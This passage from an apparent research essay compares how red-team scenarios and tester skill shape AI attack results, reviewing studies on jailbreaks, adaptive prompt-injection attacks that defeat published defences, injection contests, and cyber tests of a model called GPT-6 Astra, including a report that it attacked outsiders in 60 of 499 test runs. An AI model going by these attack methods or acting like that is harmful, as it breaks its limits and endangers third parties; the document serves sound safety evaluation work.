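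How much participants' backgrounds matter depends on what they are deciding. A single Indian participant can point out that caste is missing, and the point is just as true if she is a professor. But if six people rank the biases of India, or decide how offensive an answer must be to count as a finding, their backgrounds could easily change the result. Trained annotators in Singapore accepted only about 60% of the answers that participants had flagged as biased, both in person and online. They also found borderline cases difficult. In one, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged this as regional bias, though IMDA notes that many Indians look for a partner from their own region.

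Some participants suspect that labs want publicity or free data more than advice. A community college student at the 2023 event, whom Singh and colleagues call Zuri, saw value in changing who has power over AI but worried that companies were "just harvesting data" while appearing to listen. Singh and colleagues share some of this concern. They compare public prompting to the button for reporting a social media post, which turns a complaint into a data point. They also object that the public usually gets to test a system only after someone else has built it. They found that organisations rarely told outside consultants what had been done about the problems the consultants reported. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red-teaming without such follow-up becomes "merely a performative exercise".

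Taking part can also be unpleasant, particularly for people who have to provoke insults against their own group. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* cites research in which participants felt that they were the ones being evaluated, and notes that the psychological effects have received little study.

Public events can be worthwhile even when participants find nothing new. Singh and colleagues accept that these events may not reveal the new kinds of failure that security professionals are looking for, but value them for teaching people how models go wrong. For example, a participant may learn to distrust a chatbot's legal advice, which is useful even if the lab gets only publicity from the event.

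In the OLMo bounty, outsiders could check the developer's response because the new warning appeared on the model card. An organiser that wanted a public agenda could go further and publish every harm participants proposed, with its reasons for testing or rejecting each one. This would reveal less to attackers than publishing the harms a lab had rejected in private, because the participants would already know what they had proposed.

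## What changes when the scenario changes and the tester does not

The participants who added caste to Singapore's list of biases then tested for it themselves, so the effect of the new list is hard to separate from the effect of the new testers. Most comparisons between red teams have this problem, because two teams with different scenarios usually also have different members, tools and target models. To learn how much the scenario matters, an experimenter has to change it and keep the tester the same.

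In their 2026 study of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues changed the instructions but kept the same tester, an AI model. They suspected something like the framing effect in psychology, in which people make different decisions when the same problem is worded differently. Instructions aren't quite the same as a threat scenario, but they convey it to the tester. They name the harm, and may also describe a case or define success.

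### Thirteen differences

Feffer and colleagues began by comparing the instructions in 228 earlier exercises and methods. People carried out the attacks in 38 of them, and programs did in the other 190. The instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. Six concern the text itself: how specific it is about the risk, its length, examples, definitions of harm, rules of conduct and required format for results. The other seven concern the setup of the exercise: the testers' expertise, the system under attack, the testers' role, the scoring method, the limits on time and budget, whether testers work at the same time, and their incentives.

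Two exercises could look for the same kind of harm in the same system and give testers instructions that have almost nothing in common. In one exercise, the instructions were to make the AI "behave badly", while others named a single area of risk and divided it into categories. Some instructions were one sentence long and others ran to more than 500 words. Payment ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of professional work. People usually had limits, such as a ban on destroying data, whereas programs were often told that no law or ethical rule applied to them.

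### Forty-five versions

For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions, all written for human testers:

- Anthropic's asked for offensive or harmful answers and suggested some topics.
- Meta's asked for offensive language and defined three kinds of it.
- One from the Korean university KAIST asked for stereotypes about graduates of less prestigious universities.
- One from Gray Swan asked security professionals to attack a computer system as they would for a client.
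- AISI's, by far the longest at 373 words, set out the rules of a competition.

An AI model then rewrote each of the five texts to ask for each of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at each of three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. In the bank example, the three levels might be "financial crime", "invoice fraud" and "an email that persuades the clerk to change a supplier's account number".

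A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, was the attacker throughout. It wrote 100 prompts for each version. Most failed when sent unchanged, so it improved them with PAIR, an established method in which an attacking model repeatedly revises its prompt against the target. It attacked five open-weight models this way, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. About 17% of the attacks succeeded.

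### How far the odds moved

Feffer and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the influences on each result. It predicts whether an attack succeeds from four properties of the instructions: their level of detail, their length, and whether they contain examples or definitions of harm. It also includes a separate starting level for each risk domain, original text and target model. The further apart the starting levels of the three domains are, the more the choice of domain matters.

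The statistical model uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A typical shift between domains (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, and one between target models by about 1.31. The figure for the original texts was 1.16, after allowing for their examples and definitions.

These multipliers apply to the odds of success, so the success rate itself rises by less. A success rate of 17% means odds of 0.17 / 0.83, or about 0.205. Multiplying by 1.24 gives 0.254, and 0.254 / 1.254 is a success rate of about 20%. Multiplying by 1.31 instead gives about 21%. The domain therefore raised the rate by about three percentage points, and the target raised it by about four. Even three points is useful, since it means nearly a fifth more successful attacks from the same attacker with no extra resources.

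Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model it tests. That was true of these five models, which were similarly vulnerable. When Feffer and colleagues added a sixth target, a frontier model they don't name, the typical shift between targets rose from 1.31 to about 5.7. A shift of that size would change a base success rate of 17% to 54% or about 3.5%. The effect of changing the domain looks small by comparison. The conclusion is therefore wrong for a frontier lab, although the effect of the domain on the original five models still stands.

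### Detail, length, examples and definitions

More detail helped the attacker in only one of the three domains. For each level, the table gives the harm named and the share of attacks on the five open models that succeeded.

| Domain | Broad | Narrower | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Loss of control over one's decisions, identity or work: 19.2% | Misuse of intellectual property: 18.9% | Copying a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*: 15.3% |
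| Physical | Injury or damage to property: 14.6% | Loss of life: 13.1% | Making the poison ricin: 12.5% |
| Psychological | Harm to mental health: 20.7% | Self-harm: 16.0% | One method of self-harm: 22.7% |

Averaged over the three domains, the success rate falls from 18.3% to 16.1% and then rises to 17.3%. The rise comes from psychological harm alone. In the other two domains, each added level of detail lowers the success rate.

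Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a notorious harm triggers a model's refusals, while a broad request can avoid them. The results for GLM-5.2, the largest target, fit this explanation well. Attacks for physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, but those for loss of life or ricin succeeded only about 5% of the time. An attacker told to find any physical harm can drift towards an easier one, so the higher rate is weak evidence about poisons. Scenario writers should therefore not choose instructions by their success rate, and those worried about ricin have to ask about it specifically, even if fewer attacks succeed.

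The table also shows a flaw in the experiment's design. As the autonomy instructions become more detailed, the harm also changes, from a chatbot that takes over its user's decisions to one that copies a novel, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of changing the harm. This matters less here than it would in a study of wording, because the scenario writer chooses both the level of detail and the harm.

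Instruction length was the strongest predictor of success in the main experiment. Short instructions succeeded 18.0% of the time, medium ones 14.9% and long ones 19.2%. Feffer and colleagues guess that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it material for a convincing story, while medium ones do neither, but they support this with only a few sample prompts.

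Instructions with examples had a higher success rate than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), while instructions with definitions of harm had a lower one (15.1% against 18.7%). An example gives the attacker something to imitate, whereas a definition may narrow its search or provoke a refusal. However, only the texts from Anthropic and AISI contained examples, and only those from Meta and AISI contained definitions. Each comparison is therefore between two organisations' texts and three others', and the texts also differ in tone, rules and purpose. Meta's, for instance, told testers to avoid swear words and keep messages under 30 words, which might make an attacker less successful with or without the definitions.

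Feffer and colleagues tried to confirm these patterns with the frontier model, and their results are more mixed than their summary suggests. When the frontier model was the only target, length no longer had a clear effect. When it was the attacker, examples and definitions no longer had statistically significant effects unless Feffer and colleagues removed the part of the statistical model that accounted for other differences between the five texts. They removed it because the overlap makes the effects hard to tell apart, but it was also the main protection against mistaking one difference for another. Only the level of detail had a statistically significant effect in every analysis, and that effect was barely significant when the frontier model was the target.

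### One program and three domains

The experiment shows that changing the instructions alone can change the result, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect. An estimate of how much domains typically differ is fragile when it is based on only three, just as the estimate across models proved fragile when the sixth target model was considered. Results for fraud, cyberattacks and bad legal advice might differ much more than those for the three domains tested. Some changes of scenario certainly shift results by more than three percentage points. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking, for instance, changed by much more than that when the questions were in Chinese instead of English.

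The attacker was also a program, and not a very capable one. When told to look for misuse of intellectual property, it produced first drafts that included requests for the first page of the US Constitution, which is in the public domain, and for a logo for an imaginary coffee shop. A human tester would have recognized that neither request was misuse. Wording might affect people less because they can ignore bad instructions or work out what the writer meant, but it might affect them more if they get bored or chase a prize. Feffer and colleagues accept that a simulation can't replace a study of human testers.

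They measured success rate, not coverage (the share of relevant harms that the scenarios include). One answer the judge marked as harmful described a Red Bull logo for a new energy drink. It counted as one success, just as instructions for making a poison would. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing success rates that measure different things. They liken it to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. By that standard, the higher success rate for psychological harm doesn't make it a better scenario than physical harm.

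Measuring coverage would require counting the different harms that each set of instructions revealed, which Feffer and colleagues didn't do. They offer a few suggestive cases. In one, two texts targeted the same harm from the same model. Gray Swan's text led the attacker to pose as a forum moderator looking for distressed members, while Anthropic's led it to write a scene between a therapist and a client. A developer would learn different things from these attacks even if both failed.

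The full statistical model explains only about a tenth of the variance in the results. The four properties of the instructions account for about 6%, and the domains, texts and targets together for another 4%. Low figures are common when predicting single yes-or-no outcomes, and they don't make the average effects any less real. But whether a particular attack worked depended mostly on the exact prompt or on chance, and a skilled tester may have more control over the prompt than a scenario writer does.

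The result with the frontier model as attacker is the most relevant to whether the scenario matters more than the tester. Using that model raised success rates overall but left much of the pattern intact, so in this case both the attacker and the instructions mattered. Feffer and colleagues don't report the size of the increase, which would have been hard to interpret anyway because the frontier model also rewrote the instructions and faced a different set of targets.

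### The case for publishing the instructions

Feffer and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes an attack success rate should also publish the instructions behind it, and they call a rate without them "uninterpretable". If testers find few harms of a certain kind, the instructions may be as much the reason as the model, and no exercise can rule out a harm that nobody was asked to look for. The same is true when programs both attack and judge, because a person still wrote their instructions.

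"Uninterpretable" is too strong a word for some findings. A universal jailbreak is a problem whatever the tester's instructions were. The argument is much stronger for reassuring results, such as the 98% resistance to fraud in the bank example.

Feffer and colleagues found that some researchers publish their instructions in full, some withhold them for fear of misuse, and some mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. When publishing the exact words would be dangerous, they propose describing the instructions along the thirteen dimensions instead. They make a similar compromise themselves, printing the five texts and the risk definitions but giving the full set of attacks and answers only to researchers and safety teams who ask.

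A lab could do the same for a secret biological scenario. It could state how long the instructions were, how much time and expertise the testers had, whether they saw examples and how the lab scored the answers, without naming a pathogen. This would help outsiders compare one test with another, but not judge whether the lab had picked the right pathogen or attacker.

The experiment also offers a practical way to avoid part of the argument over who should write the scenarios. Once a lab has an automated attacker, writing new instructions for it takes very little effort. The lab could run its own version alongside one from a government institute and one from a fraud investigator, and report all three results.

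### Steering human testers

Two years earlier, in *STAR* ("SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming"), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had tried to control what human testers looked for. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, worried that testers who choose their own attacks drift towards familiar or easy ones, so that many people find the same flaw and nobody looks elsewhere.

Their solution was a template with blanks that a computer filled at random. Each tester learned which rule the chatbot should break, how hard to push and what kind of user to imitate, then chose a topic. One tester's instructions, for example, were to get the chatbot to promote dangerous goods or activities, begging, threatening or tricking it as necessary, while pretending to want an explanation. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the template also named a target group by race, gender or both.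 Under these instructions, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of Google's models in January 2024.

Weidinger and colleagues compared the conversations with three other collections: one from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming, one from the 2023 DEF CON event, and one from ordinary users who had flagged a model's bad answers. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each, used software to place similar ones near each other on a map, and divided the map into twenty clusters. The shares below combine some of those clusters.

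| Subject of the conversation | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and hatred against groups | 51% | 15% | 7% | 6% |
| Crime and malicious acts | 4% | 36% | 8% | 2% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | under 1% | 3% | 25% | 3% |
| Mathematics | under 1% | under 1% | 9% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 1% | under 1% | 30% |

The steering clearly worked, since half of STAR's conversations dealt with the subject its designers had emphasised. Weidinger and colleagues also conclude, on thinner evidence, that open-ended instructions gave no broader coverage than their structured ones. They judged coverage mainly by looking at the map, and the collections differ in models, testers, dates and prizes as well as instructions. They acknowledge that they compared existing datasets instead of running a controlled experiment.

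They were also wrong to treat DEF CON as an open-ended exercise whose participants happened to focus on personal data. The organisers' set challenges included the hidden credit card number and the faulty mathematics, and both subjects stand out in the DEF CON column. Anthropic's instructions suggested asking for help with something illegal, such as robbing a bank, and crime stands out in its column. In all three cases testers largely pursued the subjects the scenario writers had pointed them to, but the exercises differed in so many other ways that this proves nothing by itself.

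None of the writers had directed the red teams to what bothered users. Almost a third of the flagged conversations were about advice and recommendations, a subject that made up about 1% or less of each red team's work. Another 13% were about software and image analysis, which the red teams hardly touched, partly because STAR's testers couldn't upload files. Users flag what annoys them, which may not be dangerous, so a red team shouldn't simply copy their complaints. But a lab that relied on any of these three exercises would have learned little about the most common complaint.

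### Combinations of groups and choice of raters

Because STAR assigned its instructions at random, it also provides some evidence from human testers about how changing the scenario affects results. Weidinger and colleagues found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although it showed no such difference for race or gender alone. A scenario writer who listed race and gender as separate items would probably have missed this, however good the testers were.

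The choice of people also limited the choice of scenarios. Weidinger and colleagues wanted members of each target group to judge the conversations about that group. They couldn't recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men, so fewer attacks than planned targeted those groups.

Raters who belonged to the target group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The text of the paper gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables support the higher figure.) The rates were 50% and 41% for hate speech, and 44% and 41% for stereotypes, where the difference could easily be chance. Group members were more likely to object to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders gave the chatbot more credit for disclaimers. Matching the attackers to the group did not significantly change how often they succeeded.

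Raters also disagreed about what the rules meant. Some thought a story about discrimination promoted it, while others thought the story only described it. They debated whether a rule against dangerous activities covered bull riding. When two raters were far apart, a third read their reasons and gave a separate verdict. Unlike a simple majority vote, this makes the disagreement visible and lets the scenario writer see which words in the success criterion need fixing.

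### Since STAR

Later research suggests that practice has been slow to change. Most practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* considered human evaluation the most trustworthy kind but overlooked who the evaluators were. Only three had developed techniques for multi-turn conversations, although they thought these were closer to real use. By comparison, STAR's conversations averaged 16 turns.

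The KAIST text in Feffer and colleagues' experiment comes from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, which extended STAR's interest in lived experience. Twenty South Koreans who face prejudice because they attended less prestigious colleges red-teamed chatbots for that stereotype. Taking part gave them a greater sense of agency, which is a good reason to involve them but a separate one from finding more harms.

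*Towards Automated Evaluation of Socio-Technical Harms in LLMs* describes an automated system for red-teaming over several turns. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists helped draw up its list of harms, and a survey of 250 lay users helped calibrate the list. The public therefore has some influence on the list, even though a program carries out the attacks.

Feffer and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that STAR lacked, but only with a program as the tester. Researchers could run one with human testers by using STAR's generator to give people randomly chosen instructions from several scenario writers, then counting how many different harms each writer's instructions uncovered.

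## What changes when the tester changes and the scenario does not

A weak tester can make a vulnerable model look secure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked AI agents on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. A standard attack, used unchanged, never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, but a program that kept revising its attacks succeeded 75% of the time on the same benchmark.

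The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The papers introducing these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Against one called MELON, the program succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. This supports the labs' argument that inside knowledge improves testing.

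Feffer and colleagues also got higher success rates from a stronger attacker, but the gaps that Nasr and colleagues found are far larger than the three-point difference between types of harm in that experiment. The comparison overstates how much skill matters, though, because a fixed template is hardly a tester at all and the program could try up to 800 times in each scenario. A lab choosing between two competent red teams would probably see a much smaller difference.

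### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, and 29 of its scenarios matched ones that the program had attacked. Each of the 29 had at least one participant who succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the program.

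There were so few scenarios that the best person beat the program by only about two scenarios. The crowd's perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds, because hundreds of people could attempt each scenario while the program had a single run at it. People needed fewer attempts, with the best participant using as few as 50 while the program used up to 800 to reach its 69%. But participants chose how much effort to spend on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues accept that equal effort would have given a more reliable result.

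*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger set of records, covering 400 days of activity on Crucible, a website where 1,674 people attempted 30 fixed challenges. People who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked entirely by hand. Successful attempts by hand were quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones.

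Mulla and colleagues warn that the times are misleading, because nobody bothers to write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes. The success rates have a similar problem, because people who can automate an attack are probably better testers to begin with, and we can't separate the program's effect from its writer's skill using these records. Automated sessions also averaged about 470 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. Both comparisons date from 2025, so they may understate what automated attackers can do now.

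### Busy testers and skilled ones

A tester may find many failures because they made many attempts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early exercise in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. About 15% of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused a template, changing only a word or two.

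Ganguli and colleagues therefore estimated each worker's effectiveness separately from their output. They used another AI model to score how harmful the answers were, and adjusted for which model the worker had attacked and how harmful the worker's stated plan was. Some workers were particularly effective.

The models are long obsolete, and even for those models the exercise is imperfect evidence about skill, because the instructions let workers choose what to attack. Attempts to get help with lying or cheating succeeded more often than attempts to get hate speech, so a worker who preferred lying or cheating could have looked skilled by choosing an easier scenario.

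Later contests fixed the scenarios in advance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models across 41 scenarios. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the 8,648 successes. If the same 50 people made the most attempts and had the most successes, their success rate per attempt was about the same as everyone else's, roughly 3%, and they had more successes because they made more attempts.

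However, some successful attacks were worth much more than others because they worked in many scenarios rather than one. One participant wrote a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each wrote a family that worked in several scenarios. Each family had one author, which isn't surprising, since Dziemian and colleagues grouped attacks by their wording and people reuse their own.

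Attacks that worked on hard targets also transferred better to other models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, a much easier target, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5. Counting only successes gives a tester equal credit for both kinds of attack.

Gray Swan, which ran the contest, held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If the same people kept finding the most valuable attacks in new scenarios, that would be much better evidence of skill than a single leaderboard.

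### The same crowd on different scenarios

These contests also show how much results vary when a similar crowd attempts different scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed the contest that Gray Swan held with AISI, which attracted almost 2,000 participants. Participants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they attacked an agent by talking to it, and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material the agent would read. For forbidden actions, such as an illegal purchase, the figures were 4.2% and 36.8%.

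If the small bank used an agent to handle its invoices, a scenario writer who imagined only a dishonest customer typing into a chat window would miss the more dangerous route, an invoice with hidden instructions. A better tester could not make up for this omission if the rules allowed attacks only through the chat window.

Other contests had an even wider spread. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day event in which about 98% of the 217 active players solved the first of eleven challenges and about 34% solved the last. On Crucible, the share of people who solved a challenge ranged from 4% to 95%. Testers also varied widely. About 41% of Crucible's users never solved anything, although half of all users tried at most two challenges.

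Organisers often make some challenges hard on purpose, and participants choose which ones to attempt, so these ranges don't show that the scenario matters more than the tester. More importantly, a contest with a fixed list can't show how many of a model's serious flaws the list leaves out.

### Coverage multiplied by skill

As a simplified illustration of how scenarios and testers might combine, suppose the scenarios cover a share *c* of a model's serious flaws, and the testers find a share *p* of the flaws covered. The red team then finds *c* × *p* of the serious flaws.

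| Red team | Coverage (*c*) | Share of covered flaws found (*p*) | Share of all flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Better testers | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Perfect testers | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Double the coverage, same testers | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

Better testers find many more flaws, but even perfect testers can't find more than 40% of them, because the scenarios leave out the rest. Doubling the scenarios' coverage brings the same improvement with the original testers.

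The example favours spending money on scenarios only because of the numbers it uses. The formula multiplies coverage by skill, so raising whichever is lower can increase the total more. If *c* were 0.8 and *p* were 0.2, the red team would find 16% of the flaws. Perfect testers would raise that to 80%, while perfect scenarios would raise it only to 20%. A lab with a broad set of scenarios and a team of beginners should hire better testers.

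The contests give some idea of *p*. In the contest that Zou and colleagues analysed, every model failed at least once in every scenario. Better testers might have found worse failures, but only new scenarios could have increased the number in which models failed. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Better testers might have found flaws in some of the other 24. Testers' skill may therefore matter more as models become harder to attack.

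Nobody has a comparable figure for *c*. A lab can roughly estimate *p* by having a second team run the same scenarios and seeing what the first team missed. To calculate *c*, it would need a complete list of its model's flaws, and labs use red teams because they don't have one.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula ties each flaw to a particular scenario, but some flaws affect many scenarios. AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 exploited one of these. A good tester could find such a flaw from almost any starting point, so the list of scenarios matters less. The list matters more for a harm like caste bias, which a tester could easily miss while breaking every safeguard against hacking.

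The formula also assumes that testers stay within their scenario, but skilled testers often don't. Someone assigned to write the fraudulent supplier email might notice that the model also offers to script the phone call in which the clerk checks the new account number. Let *u* be the share of uncovered flaws that testers find in this way. The total share found is then *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *u*. With *c* at 0.4, *p* at 0.9 and *u* at 0.1, the total is 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42, just above the supposed ceiling of 0.4.

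Anthropic's early exercise offers some evidence for this. While testing the models informally, its own staff found successful types of attack missing from the crowdworkers' data. Their familiarity with the models may explain this as much as their skill, but either way, different testers widened the coverage without a new written scenario.

Open instructions alone helped the crowdworkers much less. Ganguli and colleagues gave them fairly open instructions but saw no attacks that asked the models to write harmful code, even though the models had been trained partly on code. They suggest that recruiting more domain experts might have produced such attacks, or that the instructions could have mentioned them. They had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity, and admit that they don't know how to balance that against more specific guidance. Open instructions probably help most when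 the tester already knows what else to try.

Finally, the formula treats *p* as a property of the testers, but a badly written scenario can lower it. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that testers need a specific goal, a clearly defined task and a way to measure success. They base this on practice at Scale AI rather than an experiment, but Anthropic's exercise illustrates the problem, because testers can't aim well when reviewers disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic didn't define "harmful" for the crowdworkers, and when reviewers later rated a sample of the attacks on a five-point scale, their agreement was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to success or failure.

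Restrictive rules can also hide differences in skill. Wang and colleagues note that models trained to resist attacks in a single message remain highly vulnerable over a longer conversation. If the scenario allows only one message, an excellent tester may do no better than a mediocre one, and the lab may wrongly conclude that skill makes little difference. A scenario can also inflate testers' success rates. Dziemian and colleagues showed participants the whole conversation before the attack and told them exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers would seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

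### An experiment to separate the two

To separate the effects of scenario and skill, researchers would have to vary both and test every combination on the same model with the same safeguards. For example, a lab, a government institute, a panel of domain experts and a group from the general public might each write a set of scenarios. The researchers would then recruit beginners, experienced testers and leading specialists, and randomly assign people from each skill level to one of the four sets. With ten people in each of the twelve combinations, they would need 120 testers.

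Everyone would get the same time, tools and number of attempts. Judges who didn't know which writer or tester produced a finding would decide whether it was serious and whether it duplicated another. The researchers would count distinct serious flaws, and separately count flaws outside the assigned scenario. Nobody has a complete list of flaws, so all the flaws that anyone found could serve as a rough substitute.

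If the totals differed more between scenario writers than between testers of different skill levels, that would support the claim that the choice of scenario matters more than the tester's skill. If the specialists found about as much with every set of scenarios, their skill would be making up for weak scenarios. If skill helped a great deal with one writer's scenarios and hardly at all with another's, it would make little sense to ask which matters more in general.

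The result would depend on whom the researchers recruited. Comparing novices with the world's best attackers would make the tester's skill look decisive, and comparing a careful writer with a careless one would make the scenario look decisive. The researchers would therefore need testers and writers whom a lab might realistically use. They would also need at least two writers of each kind, because otherwise one poor panel of experts would make all experts look bad.

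None of the studies cited here compares both testers and scenario writers. Feffer and colleagues varied the instructions but didn't cleanly compare testers. Nasr and colleagues compared testers on identical scenarios, without rival writers. The Gray Swan contests come closest in scale, with hundreds of people and dozens of scenarios on the same models, but participants chose what to attempt, and the organisers didn't compare different writers' scenarios.

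Gray Swan could begin some of this work with its existing records of who attempted what. Ganguli and colleagues' method for estimating each worker's effectiveness could also estimate each scenario's difficulty from those records. The results would show how much success on a fixed list depends on the person and how much on the scenario. To learn about coverage as well, Gray Swan could invite competing scenario writers to a future round and randomly assign participants to their scenarios.

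## One model, several scenario writers: the tests of GPT-6 Astra

The testing of GPT-6 Astra offers a rough natural comparison of scenario writers, though nobody has run an experiment that separates the effect of the scenario from that of the tester's skill. In the months around the model's release in September 2026, OpenAI, AISI, SecureBio and several private firms tested it, mostly with scenarios they wrote themselves. They had different access, time and criteria for success, so every difference between their results has more than one possible cause.

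Most details in the table come from OpenAI's system card. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds results from Irregular, a private firm that measures how well AI models can hack. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a cyber range called Zero Energy.

| Tester | Scenario | Who wrote it | Model and safeguards | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experts | Find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system | OpenAI | Astra; safeguards not stated | 41 hours for the browser, up to 12 for the operating system | Astra broke into both |
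| Irregular | FrontierCyber, 226 challenges on real software and hardware | Irregular | Astra; safeguards not stated | Not published | 86 solved, including none of the seven hardest |
| AISI | Zero Energy, a simulated company network | AISI with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre | GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra; safeguards off | Fastest run about 5 hours and $50 | Both models broke in on every completed run |
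| OpenAI | A very hard hacking task with a forbidden shortcut nearby | OpenAI, building on an academic benchmark | Astra; safeguards off | Maximum reasoning effort | No attempts on the shortcut |
| AISI | A simulated hacking test with the internet apparently left on | AISI | Astra before release; safeguards off | 200 turns per run, maximum reasoning effort | Attacks on outsiders in 60 of 499 runs |
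| SecureBio | Harmful and harmless biology requests | Specialists with PhDs | Astra; safeguards on | Not published | 82.9% of the harmful requests refused |
| Four private firms | Any jailbreak that unlocks forbidden behaviour | The firms chose the attacks and OpenAI set the criteria | Astra; safeguards on | Not published | No jailbreak met the criteria |

### Who did the attacking

In the first five tests, Astra was the attacker. OpenAI's experts monitored its work on the browser and the operating system for safety and checked the results, but the rules barred them from offering ideas or steering the research. People contributed their skill by building the tests, so the results are useful evidence about scenarios. They can't show how much more a better human attacker would have found.

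In one case, OpenAI and SecureBio appear to have given Astra the same virology questions, which SecureBio had supplied. Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's test and 57.8% in SecureBio's. Counting refusals as correct raises OpenAI's figure to 63.1%, so the scoring rule changed the result more than the tester did. But a tester's skill can make little difference when the questions are fixed.

The safeguard setting matters far more than either. OpenAI asked Astra to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attacker could use a flaw. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders. A test with the safeguards off may be good evidence of the model's ability but almost no evidence of what a stranger could get from the public product.

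### Two verdicts on hardened software

OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, along with ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that the build Astra had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed no more than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

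Partly because of these results, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its framework. A model can reach this level by developing working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only the general goal.

Irregular tested the same model and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In Irregular's browser test, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in the part that runs JavaScript and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that separates a compromised web page from the rest of the computer. Astra's attack in OpenAI's test escaped the sandbox, but the attack in Irregular's test would have needed a second flaw to do so in an ordinary browser.

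Time may explain much of the difference. If OpenAI had stopped after 24 hours, it would have had no browser attack to report. Irregular spread its effort over 226 challenges and has not published how long each attempt lasted. It also kept the model off the public internet.

The two testers also reported success differently. OpenAI describes two successes, against a browser and an operating system, from "several" long evaluations, without saying how many targets Astra failed to break. These successes prove that Astra can attack some hardened systems, but they don't show that it can attack "many", and they give no success rate. Irregular published the failures too, so readers can see that Astra failed most of its medium and hard challenges.

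The failure on the seven hardest challenges is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model able to solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular had also sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very good, so scenario writers may not know which challenges will be difficult for a model. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard. For its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 14%, 15% and 17%.

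OpenAI got the more alarming result, even though a lab might be expected to write gentle scenarios for its own model. One possible reason is that hacking ability is also a selling point, since OpenAI offers it to defenders. But the Critical rating also brought delays and restrictions, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation.

### Zero Energy and the missing defenders

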